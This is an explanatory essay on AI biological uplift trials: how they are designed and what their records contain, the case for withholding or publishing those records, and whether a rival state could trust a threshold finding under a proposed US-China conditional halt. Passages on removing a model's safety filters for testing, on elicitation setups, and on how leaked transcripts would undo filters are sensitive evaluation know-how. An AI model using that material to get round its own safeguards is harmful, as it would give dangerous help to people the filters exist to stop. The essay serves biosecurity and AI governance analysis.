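# Secret Biological Uplift Trials and Whether Rival States Can Believe Their Results

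## Biological uplift trials and why a rival state would have to believe one

A biological uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with laboratory or planning work that could lead to a biological weapon. One group works with the model, another has only ordinary resources such as the internet, and researchers compare their results. AI companies and governments increasingly rely on such trials when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They withhold much of what a trial produces because the details could help an attacker.

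A government can pass a law requiring a company in its own country to open its files, but it cannot impose that requirement on a rival state. If two rival states agreed to stop some AI training once a trial showed a dangerous result, one of them would have to stop based on evidence that the other had gathered and would not disclose.

### How a trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to work with or without the model, so that skill and experience are spread about evenly across the two groups and any remaining difference is probably due to the model. Both groups get the same tasks and the same time. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, they use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. Graders then mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

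In an invented trial with 50 people in each group, 10 succeed without the model (20%) and 20 succeed with it (40%). The ratio between these rates is 2, which is what people usually mean when they say a model "doubles" someone's chances. With so few people, chance alone can change the ratio a good deal. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from just above 1 to about 3.8. If the tasks are harder, and only 2 of 50 succeed without the model and 4 of 50 with it, the ratio is still 2, but the interval runs from about 0.4 to about 10, so the trial shows very little about whether the model helps. A government told only that the ratio was 2 cannot tell which of these trials took place.

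Real trials are often about this small. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies of language models, in biology and in other fields such as cybersecurity and software engineering. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised with at least two groups. The median study had 110 participants, and the range was from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Six of the studies dealt with biology or biological risk. Fourteen of the specialists worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, so we can learn little from the interviews about what developers do in private, and nothing about Chinese practice.

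The word "uplift" implies a benefit, but some studies find that people with the model do no better than people without it. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that studies often blur how well people use a model for a task today with how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. Safety decisions usually depend on how people will use the model in the years to come, which a trial run this month doesn't measure.

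### What the trial record contains

The trial record is everything a finished trial produces, of which the ratio is a small part, and each part lets a reader check something different.

| Part of the record | What it holds | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The plan: who takes part, how the researchers allocate them, how long they get, what counts as success | Seeing whether the researchers chose their measure before they saw the data |
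| Tasks | The exact exercises and the marking scheme | Judging whether the proxy tasks really need the dangerous skills |
| Model version and settings | Which model, with which tools, instructions and safety filters | Knowing what the result is a result about |
| Raw data | Each participant's scores, times and absences | Recomputing the success rates and spotting people who dropped out |
| Chat transcripts | The exchanges between participants and the model | Seeing whether the help came from the model, and how hard people pressed for it |
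| Notebooks | Participants' own notes of their laboratory work | Confirming that a success happened, and finding out why others failed |
| Analysis | The calculations behind the ratio and its interval | Catching mistakes and selective counting |
| Result | The success rates, the ratio and the conclusion | Deciding what to do |

The parts matter because uplift trials go wrong in ways that the result alone does not reveal. Developers constantly update their models, so participants may finish a trial with a different model from the one they started with. People in the control group can also open a chatbot on their own phones. If half of the control group in the first invented trial had done so, and the chatbot had helped them as much as the model on trial helped the other group, the control group's success rate would have been 30% instead of 20%, and the measured ratio would have been 1.3 instead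 of the true 2. The published figure would look plausible, and readers could detect the problem only from the logs or some other record of what participants did.

Model version and settings also matter for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model will look weaker than it is if its safety filters make it refuse half of all questions, or if the people using it have never learned how.

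The decision to withhold all this is based on two kinds of risk. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity draws bad actors to a method or model they would otherwise have overlooked.

Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often give outsiders only high-level results and omit key details of method for safety reasons. Of the 16 studies in their interviews, nine were public and four were under review. The teams behind the other three did not expect to publish, for security or commercial reasons. Some trials are more open, including one that the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025.

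### The conditional halt

A threshold finding is a statement of whether a model has crossed an agreed level of dangerous capability. In the invented trial, the level might be "doubles a novice's success rate on these tasks". A conditional halt is a proposed agreement under which states stop some AI training after such a finding. The parties would agree beforehand on the level, the kind of trial that counts and which training stops. One party, the sponsor state, would later run a trial and report the finding, and the others would then be obliged to act.

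This is only a proposal, and there is no sign that any states had such an agreement in force by late November 2026. It also differs from some politicians' calls to stop AI development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported. The pause she called for does not depend on a test result. A conditional halt lets training continue until someone measures something alarming, so it is easier to accept in advance but relies far more on the measurement.

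Most of the burden falls on the rival state, which would have to stop training because of a finding without having seen the record behind it. That burden is large when both sides see AI as a race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A halt at that point would prevent the state behind from closing the gap, while the state in front would lose progress but keep its lead.

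When the sponsor reports that a model has crossed the threshold, the rival will wonder whether the danger is real or whether the sponsor has found a respectable reason to stop a race it is leading. The claim is more credible because the sponsor has to halt too, provided the rival can see that it has stopped. The rival would want to see in the record what the tasks were and how the control group was treated, because easy tasks or a control group with poor internet access can produce a high uplift ratio from a model that adds little.

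If a rival accepts a finding that the threshold has not been crossed, the sponsor goes on training and the rival gives up its claim to a halt. If the finding is wrong, the sponsor has a model that could help someone start an epidemic that spreads across borders. It is also harder to show that the threshold has not been crossed than that it has. If 5 of 50 people succeed in each group, the ratio is 1 and the interval runs from about 0.3 to about 3.2, so the result is consistent with a model that triples people's chances as well as one that does nothing. A trial can also miss an effect because the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, and a sponsor that wants to keep training has little reason to try harder. The rival would want to know how many people took part and to see the model settings and transcripts, which show how much effort the testers made.

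An agreement that addressed only one of these doubts would leave the sponsor free to exploit the other. For example, a system for confirming alarms would not help if a state never raised one.

### US-China contact up to November 2026

The United States and China, the two states that matter most here, began to talk about AI risk in 2026, but nothing they have announced covers the results of uplift trials, let alone the records.

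The US and China had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) in Fortune. President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week put the talks on a regular footing. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and meet again by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. China's State Council published almost the same terms under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts.

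The incident channel comes closest to a way for one state to tell the other about a dangerous model. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The specialists VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen summit thought of events that had already done harm or broken a boundary, such as an AI agent getting into another country's websites without permission or an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

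A trial result is different because researchers have only measured what people could do with a model. Nothing has escaped and nobody has been attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution included "unexpected behavior during AI research" among the possible incidents, which could be read generously to include an alarming trial, but neither government has offered that reading. Even if one did, the sponsor would be using the channel to claim that a threshold had been crossed, and the rival would be no better able to check the claim.

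In remarks for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, also reports this expectation, along with a shared aim of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Bessent described only an expected exchange of methods, but such an exchange would still be useful for a conditional halt. If both sides ran trials to a common protocol, with the same kinds of task and the same rules for the control group, a rival would at least know what a reported ratio of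 2 was supposed to mean, though not whether the sponsor had followed the protocol.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. The account does not mention tests. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The agreement might one day mean a shared threshold for dangerous capability, but it might equally mean very little, since VOA reported that at the same summit Trump declared his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

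The one specific outcome of the talks concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a promise can survive for a while without monitoring because neither side has to give up anything at once, whereas a conditional halt would require a visible sacrifice on the day of the finding.

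McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce there.

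## The case for withholding the details

Biosecurity researchers argued for keeping some biological knowledge private well before anyone ran an uplift trial. They reasoned that a good description of how to do something can be as dangerous as the germ or toxin itself, and that nobody can take it back once it is public. Much of a trial record consists of such descriptions, and AI developers now make the same argument to defend their secrecy.

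### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes ways that true information can do harm, including data hazards and idea hazards. Data hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Idea hazards come from a general idea even without the details, because a capable person may need only the idea. Bostrom adds that demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A published trial result is such a demonstration. Someone who reads that novices succeeded twice as often with a certain model learns that the attempt is worth making and which model to use, though not how to do it.

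Attention hazards arise because an attacker has to work out which of many ways to do harm are most likely to succeed. Experts who publish their greatest worries do part of that work for him. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their findings are to an enemy. Uplift trials are an extreme case, because their designers try to pick tasks that represent the most important steps.

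*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) offers rules of thumb for deciding what to protect. The first is to consider how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish.

It matters a great deal whether a document reveals which step of an attack is the hard one and how people got past it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must complete four steps and has a 90% chance at each of three but only a 10% chance at the fourth. His chance of completing all four is about 7%. Information that makes one of the easy steps certain raises that to about 8%, while information that improves his chance at the hard step to 50% raises it to about 36%.

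Lewis and colleagues noted that the hardest part may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down in papers and that may be an important barrier to misuse. This is probably the best reason to treat trial records more carefully than ordinary research. In a laboratory trial, inexperienced people write down what they tried and receive plain-language corrections from a model, so the records can contain the knowledge that papers leave out.

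They also advised caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain, since underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. For the same reason, they concluded that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. Uplift trials produce this information, so the advice gives researchers a reason to run trials and report the findings as well as to guard the details.

### What an attacker could take from each part

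The tasks are the most obvious thing to protect. Each proxy task is harmless alone, but the full set shows which skills experts believe decide success or failure. The marking scheme shows what good work looks like at each step.

Chat transcripts contain troubleshooting advice and show how participants phrased their questions and which follow-ups got a useful answer. Testers often give participants a version of the model without its safety filters, to learn what the model can do at its most helpful. Transcripts from such a trial include answers that the public version would refuse to give, so publishing them would undo the filters for every question the participants asked. Lab notebooks carry a similar risk, because the record of a failed attempt and its correction may be more useful to a novice than a polished description of success.

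Publishing the model's settings could spare an attacker the work of elicitation. Testers may spend weeks finding the tools and instructions that get the best work out of a model, and an attacker with access to the same model, or a similar one, could copy their setup in an afternoon.

If the labels describe the tasks, raw data would show where unaided people get stuck and where the model gets them through. An attacker would learn very little from a table of scores for "task 1" to "task 8", but a statistician could still use it to recompute the success rates. The headline result reveals even less, though an attacker could still learn from it which of several models is worth stealing or tricking.

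Most of the protocol and the analysis seems less useful to an attacker. Someone building a weapon gains nothing from knowing how many people took part, how researchers assigned them to groups, how long they had or whether anyone collected their phones. A protocol could help an attacker if it includes a full threat model, which describes who might attack, with what and by which route. The case for secrecy is strong for tasks, transcripts, notebooks and elicitation methods, and weak for much of the rest. When developers withhold the rest too, their reasons may be more commercial, as they partly were for the unpublished studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews.

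### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The companies set out their own position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models. After discussions with experts, it sorted the information from biological safety tests into three tiers. These tests include uplift studies, automated question sets and red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model.

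| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; outline of the enhancements testers made to the model\* |
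| 3. Private | Those who must guard against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The asterisks mark items whose tier may change with the result.

Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that wider circulation will do no harm, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to publish. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because societies already invest too little in gathering and spreading knowledge.

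For uplift studies, the Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods private or within trusted networks. The public would get a summary covering the study's outline, the kind of people who took part, the main findings and the limitations. The Forum does not mention transcripts or notebooks by name, but transcripts could easily count as evidence of a model's specific weaknesses and so fall into the most restricted tier.

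Its list of trusted recipients includes "relevant government agencies", but it does not discuss foreign governments. The scheme gives developers no guidance on what to do if the Chinese government asks for the detailed methods behind an American finding, or if the US government asks for those behind a Chinese one.

Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the Forum found too little consensus to put this in the public tier. It suggested that developers could instead publish how much effort they made, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as the use of tools. The number of hours would help a rival who worried that the sponsor had barely tried, and would give away almost nothing, though the rival could not verify it.

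Secrecy under the scheme need not be permanent. The Forum allows information about a specific weakness to circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. But this might be too late for the parties to a conditional halt, who would have to decide within weeks.

#### When the result changes the tier

The Forum's asterisks matter a lot for agreements between states. A developer would normally name the model it tested, for example, but the Forum advises against this if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall level of risk.

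Some experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose more in every category when they claim that a model lacks a capability. These experts argued that if the model cannot do the dangerous thing, a record of its attempts should contain little that is dangerous. They also said outsiders need the details to judge whether the claim is sound.

This would help a rival check the kind of finding that is hardest to check. The reply is that the first reason depends on the claim being true. If the testers drew out too little of the model's ability, the record still lists well-chosen tasks that a better model may complete a year later. Even after an honest negative result, keeping the tasks secret would be justified, but keeping the model's failed answers secret would be much harder to defend.

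An alarming result leaves the rival worse off, because the rival would be asked to stop training just when the sponsor had the best reason to publish nothing beyond a phrase such as "high risk". The rule itself can also leak information. If developers name the model only when the result is reassuring, a reader who knows the custom can guess that a result was alarming when the name is missing. Developers could avoid this only by deciding what to publish before they see the data.

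### What Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026

Few developers had a trial of this kind to report when the Forum published its tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, listed one for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

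Anthropic disclosed that outline in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave a longer account, with a similar division between what it disclosed and what it withheld. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to general users, while vetted partners can use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted.

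Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new types of weapon that could do such damage.

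Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, while admitting that it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model has. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model was close to that threshold and could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts.

As a precaution, a company can treat a model as having reached a threshold without measuring its capabilities exactly. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching protections are in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. That makes sense for a company deciding which safeguards to switch on, but a state asked to stop training would want a quantified finding.

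On the human trials, Anthropic published the following:

- For its trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, it gave the number and make-up of the teams: five teams of three, each with a biologist who held a PhD, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and no plan survived scrutiny without critical gaps.
- For its trial on new chemical agents, it reported that seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet. It said that the model gave significant uplift over the internet-only group.
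- For a harmless exercise in plant science, it reported that six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The biology section does not include marking rubrics, transcripts or scores for individual teams, or the success rates and confidence intervals a reader would need to compute an uplift ratio. Anthropic mentions an internet-only group in the chemistry trial but not in the biology trial, where the evidence of uplift is what the teams reported. An uplift trial is usually defined as having a control group, so a reader cannot tell from the card whether the biology trial qualifies.

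Anthropic also reported that all five biological teams settled on the same broad class of agent, but did not name the class. The omission is easy to defend, because an attacker could learn from the name what five independent teams with a strong model thought most promising, while readers hardly need it to judge the trial. Withholding the scores is harder to defend, since a table of marks for five anonymous teams would not guide an attacker. Anthropic disclosed more about the crop exercise, including the fungus and the specialists' fields, presumably because the task was defensive.

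It also gave exact scores for the automated tests. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The earlier models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.57, 0.50 and 0.47. Anyone can use these figures to rank Anthropic's models by virology knowledge, which could help an attacker choose one. The ranking is less useful than it looks, because the public versions have classifiers meant to block dangerous requests.

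Anthropic also kept some tasks private so that it could be confident the model had not been trained on the answers. For two automated tests, it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished sequences. If the tasks in any uplift trial become public, the next model may be trained on them.

Later cards reached similar conclusions. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. On 1 September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. It has since given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5, and again says it is treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

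Outside reviewers have to work from these summaries. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* assessed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 judgement and found that most of it rested on people reporting what the model did badly, such as strategic judgement and original ideas. The reviewers wrote that these tests "may involve fewer than ten experts", with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They could not state even the number of experts with confidence, though publishing it would do very little harm.

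### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists have already argued over whether to publish a result while restricting its details. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between laboratory mammals. Lewis and colleagues recount that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. H5N1 rarely infects people, but 454 of the 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and early 2018 were fatal.

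The US government had funded the research, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials and editors then looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists and health authorities with a need to know, but did not find a workable one in time. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full later that year.

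Opponents of publication feared the genetic sequences would make it much easier to build a dangerous strain. Supporters wanted laboratories around the world to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, because every mutation in the modified virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues thought the arguments remained largely unresolved.

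The episode shows a problem with imposing secrecy late, which could arise in any field. By the time the board gave its advice, Fouchier had spoken in public and the dispute had become international news. Lewis and colleagues warned that late attempts at secrecy draw attention to the hazard and show attackers which approaches experts fear. They recommended deciding what to keep secret before the work begins. The organisers of an uplift trial can do that more easily than Fouchier could, because they know from the start that some of what they produce will be sensitive.

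Supporters of secrecy can fairly reply that the best argument for publishing the flu papers was their use in disease surveillance, and that few health authorities would need a transcript of a novice talking to a chatbot. Disclosing a trial record mainly lets others check it, and a small number of qualified people can do that. But in the flu case, the governments most involved, those of the United States and the Netherlands, were allies, and the scientists wanted to cooperate. They still could not agree within a few months on who should see two papers, so rivals could hardly expect to work out such an arrangement quickly after an alarming trial.

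A less famous case from 2013 shows that secrecy can do harm even when scientists act in good faith. Two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers got permission to publish without the genetic sequence, so nobody could use it to make the toxin. Withholding it also kept out most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they contradicted the original findings on the sequence and the antitoxins. The false alarm had lasted partly because so few people could examine the evidence, and a threshold finding based on a sealed trial record could go uncorrected for the same reason.

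### Information that is already public

The most common objection to withholding trial records is that they contain little new information. Textbooks and journals already describe most laboratory techniques, and a determined attacker can read them. On this view, secrecy mainly inconveniences honest researchers.

Bostrom thought that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is public. Most of the enormous literature is irrelevant to an attacker, and a short list of the parts that matter would save him years. Lewis and colleagues gave two historical examples in which attention alone seems to have done damage, without anyone handing over a technique. The public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva agreements suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

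Lewis and colleagues argued that whether easily rediscovered information is safe to share depends on who might misuse it. If the only likely misusers are few and highly skilled, it can circulate freely, since they probably have it already. If there are many unskilled ones, even an easy insight may be one that most of them would never reach alone. Uplift trials of novices concern the second group, so this is a good reason to withhold their records, though a state with its own weapons scientists may be a different matter.

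Capable AI models weaken the reply somewhat. An attacker who can use a strong model without safeguards can ask it to search the literature and explain the difficult parts, so a published list of tasks would save him less time than it would have in 2011. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that information can become more or less hazardous as technology changes. But the attacker would gain more than before from knowing which model to use and how to get the most out of it. A developer might therefore reasonably be less strict about textbook material and guard its elicitation methods more closely.

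Bostrom also saw dangers in secrecy. He warned that clumsy attempts at suppression can make an adversary value an idea more highly, and noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. An AI company that announces an alarming result and then locks away the record signals to spies and thieves that the record is valuable. It also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a real hazard from an embarrassing flaw in the trial. Lewis and colleagues wanted researchers to look for options between complete openness and complete secrecy, and suggested, for example, verifying who gains access to a particular piece of information.

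## The case for publishing more than a summary

Critics of this secrecy apply the ordinary scientific rule that a result no outsider can examine should carry little weight. The rule holds even when nobody is lying, because honest researchers miscount, choose poor measures and misread their own data, and often someone else has to find the mistake.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that the strength of a claim should depend on how far outsiders can verify it, and they describe four levels. At the lowest, disclosure, researchers state which open practices they followed, such as registering their plan before they began. At the second, sharing, they make the plan, data and code available for others to use. At the third, verification, an independent party confirms that this material is complete and that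 the code produces the reported numbers. At the highest, repeatability, outsiders rerun the analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, or run the experiment again with new people. A summary alone reaches the disclosure level at best.

Kelly and colleagues support the scale with figures from large efforts to check research in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of published claims hold up when researchers test them on new data. When independent analysts reanalyse the original data, 74% reach the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% get close to the same number. The 34% matters more for a conditional halt because a threshold such as "doubles a novice's success rate" is numerical, so two competent teams could agree that a model helps people and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Uplift trials may do better or worse, and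 Kelly and colleagues admit that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

### What specialists find missing

People who run uplift trials complain that published summaries leave out how the trials were done. A developer may describe a trial in only a few lines of a system card. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that from such cards "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done". The specialist could not tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise, even though publishing these details would not help an attacker.

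Readers also need to know which route to a weapon a trial covered. Researchers have to narrow down the possible routes before they can study any, and another specialist warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. A government that reads only "no uplift" may assume the result applies to every route.

The specialists proposed several remedies:

- Researchers could write a right to publish into their contracts with developers. This depends on bargaining power, and a team that needs a developer's model to run its trial may not have much.
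- An advisory board could judge the information hazards independently of the research team. For a trial about bioterrorism, it would include national security advisers.
- Reports could come in several versions, with more sensitive detail for smaller audiences, much as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.
- Developers could keep a fixed copy of the model and let outside researchers use it in a secure setting, so that others could later test the same model without the developer releasing it.

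Paskov and colleagues collected these ideas but did not test them. Several specialists they interviewed also said that trials with AI models leave unusually rich logs of what people asked and what they did with the answers, so researchers can check afterwards how participants behaved.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more precise list of what a developer should publish, drawn up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that the model itself answers.

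| Group | Criteria | What a developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability; a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts blacked out |
| Construction and marking | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the marking scheme and who checked it; who or what did the marking, and how far the markers agreed |
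| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and effort that testers used to bring out its ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had; or why there is no human comparison, and what readers can use instead |
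| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; how the model may improve in the coming months; how long the safety team had to consider the results before release; any serious disagreement |

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues hold that outsiders can properly scrutinise a set of tests only if the developer fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

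A rival state would care most about the criteria that stop a sponsor from moving the threshold after seeing the result. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers, an imaginary developer registers its threshold with an outside body before testing. A score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks a skill, so the developer cannot later decide that 70% is also reassuring.

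McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts on STREAM and changed or dropped criteria the experts thought too sensitive. A developer can also leave out a hazardous detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a national AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. Supporters of openness can therefore argue that a developer could satisfy nearly all of STREAM without helping an attacker.

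STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report makes its flaws clear. A dishonest developer could also invent every figure, although a long, specific report gives investigators more chances to catch a contradiction than a short one.

The standard does not cover trials with people, but McCaslin and colleagues added some early advice on them. They want researchers to disclose as much about task design as they can without creating information hazards, including how they chose the tasks, why they measured success as they did and whether they consulted experts. They also want researchers to state the limits of each trial, for example that a few days in a laboratory may not show what a novice could learn in months.

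#### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria that applied, at least one company fully satisfied eight, at least one partly satisfied another eight, and none satisfied the other seven even in part. In particular, the scorers found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

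Two examples show how a harmless omission can mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so o3 looked no better. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, required models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

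All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that others might judge some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. The reports they scored predate STREAM and are now well over a year old. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed, so the scores are better evidence of what companies left out before they had a common list of what to report than of what they leave out now.

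### The Active Site trial

The best example of a more open uplift trial is the one that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday on five harmless tasks, such as growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Together the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

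The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning their group. Nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

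A sponsor could truthfully summarise this as "no significant uplift", and many readers would take that as good news. It is weak reassurance, because the interval includes the possibility that the model more than doubles people's chances of success. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The tasks also proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

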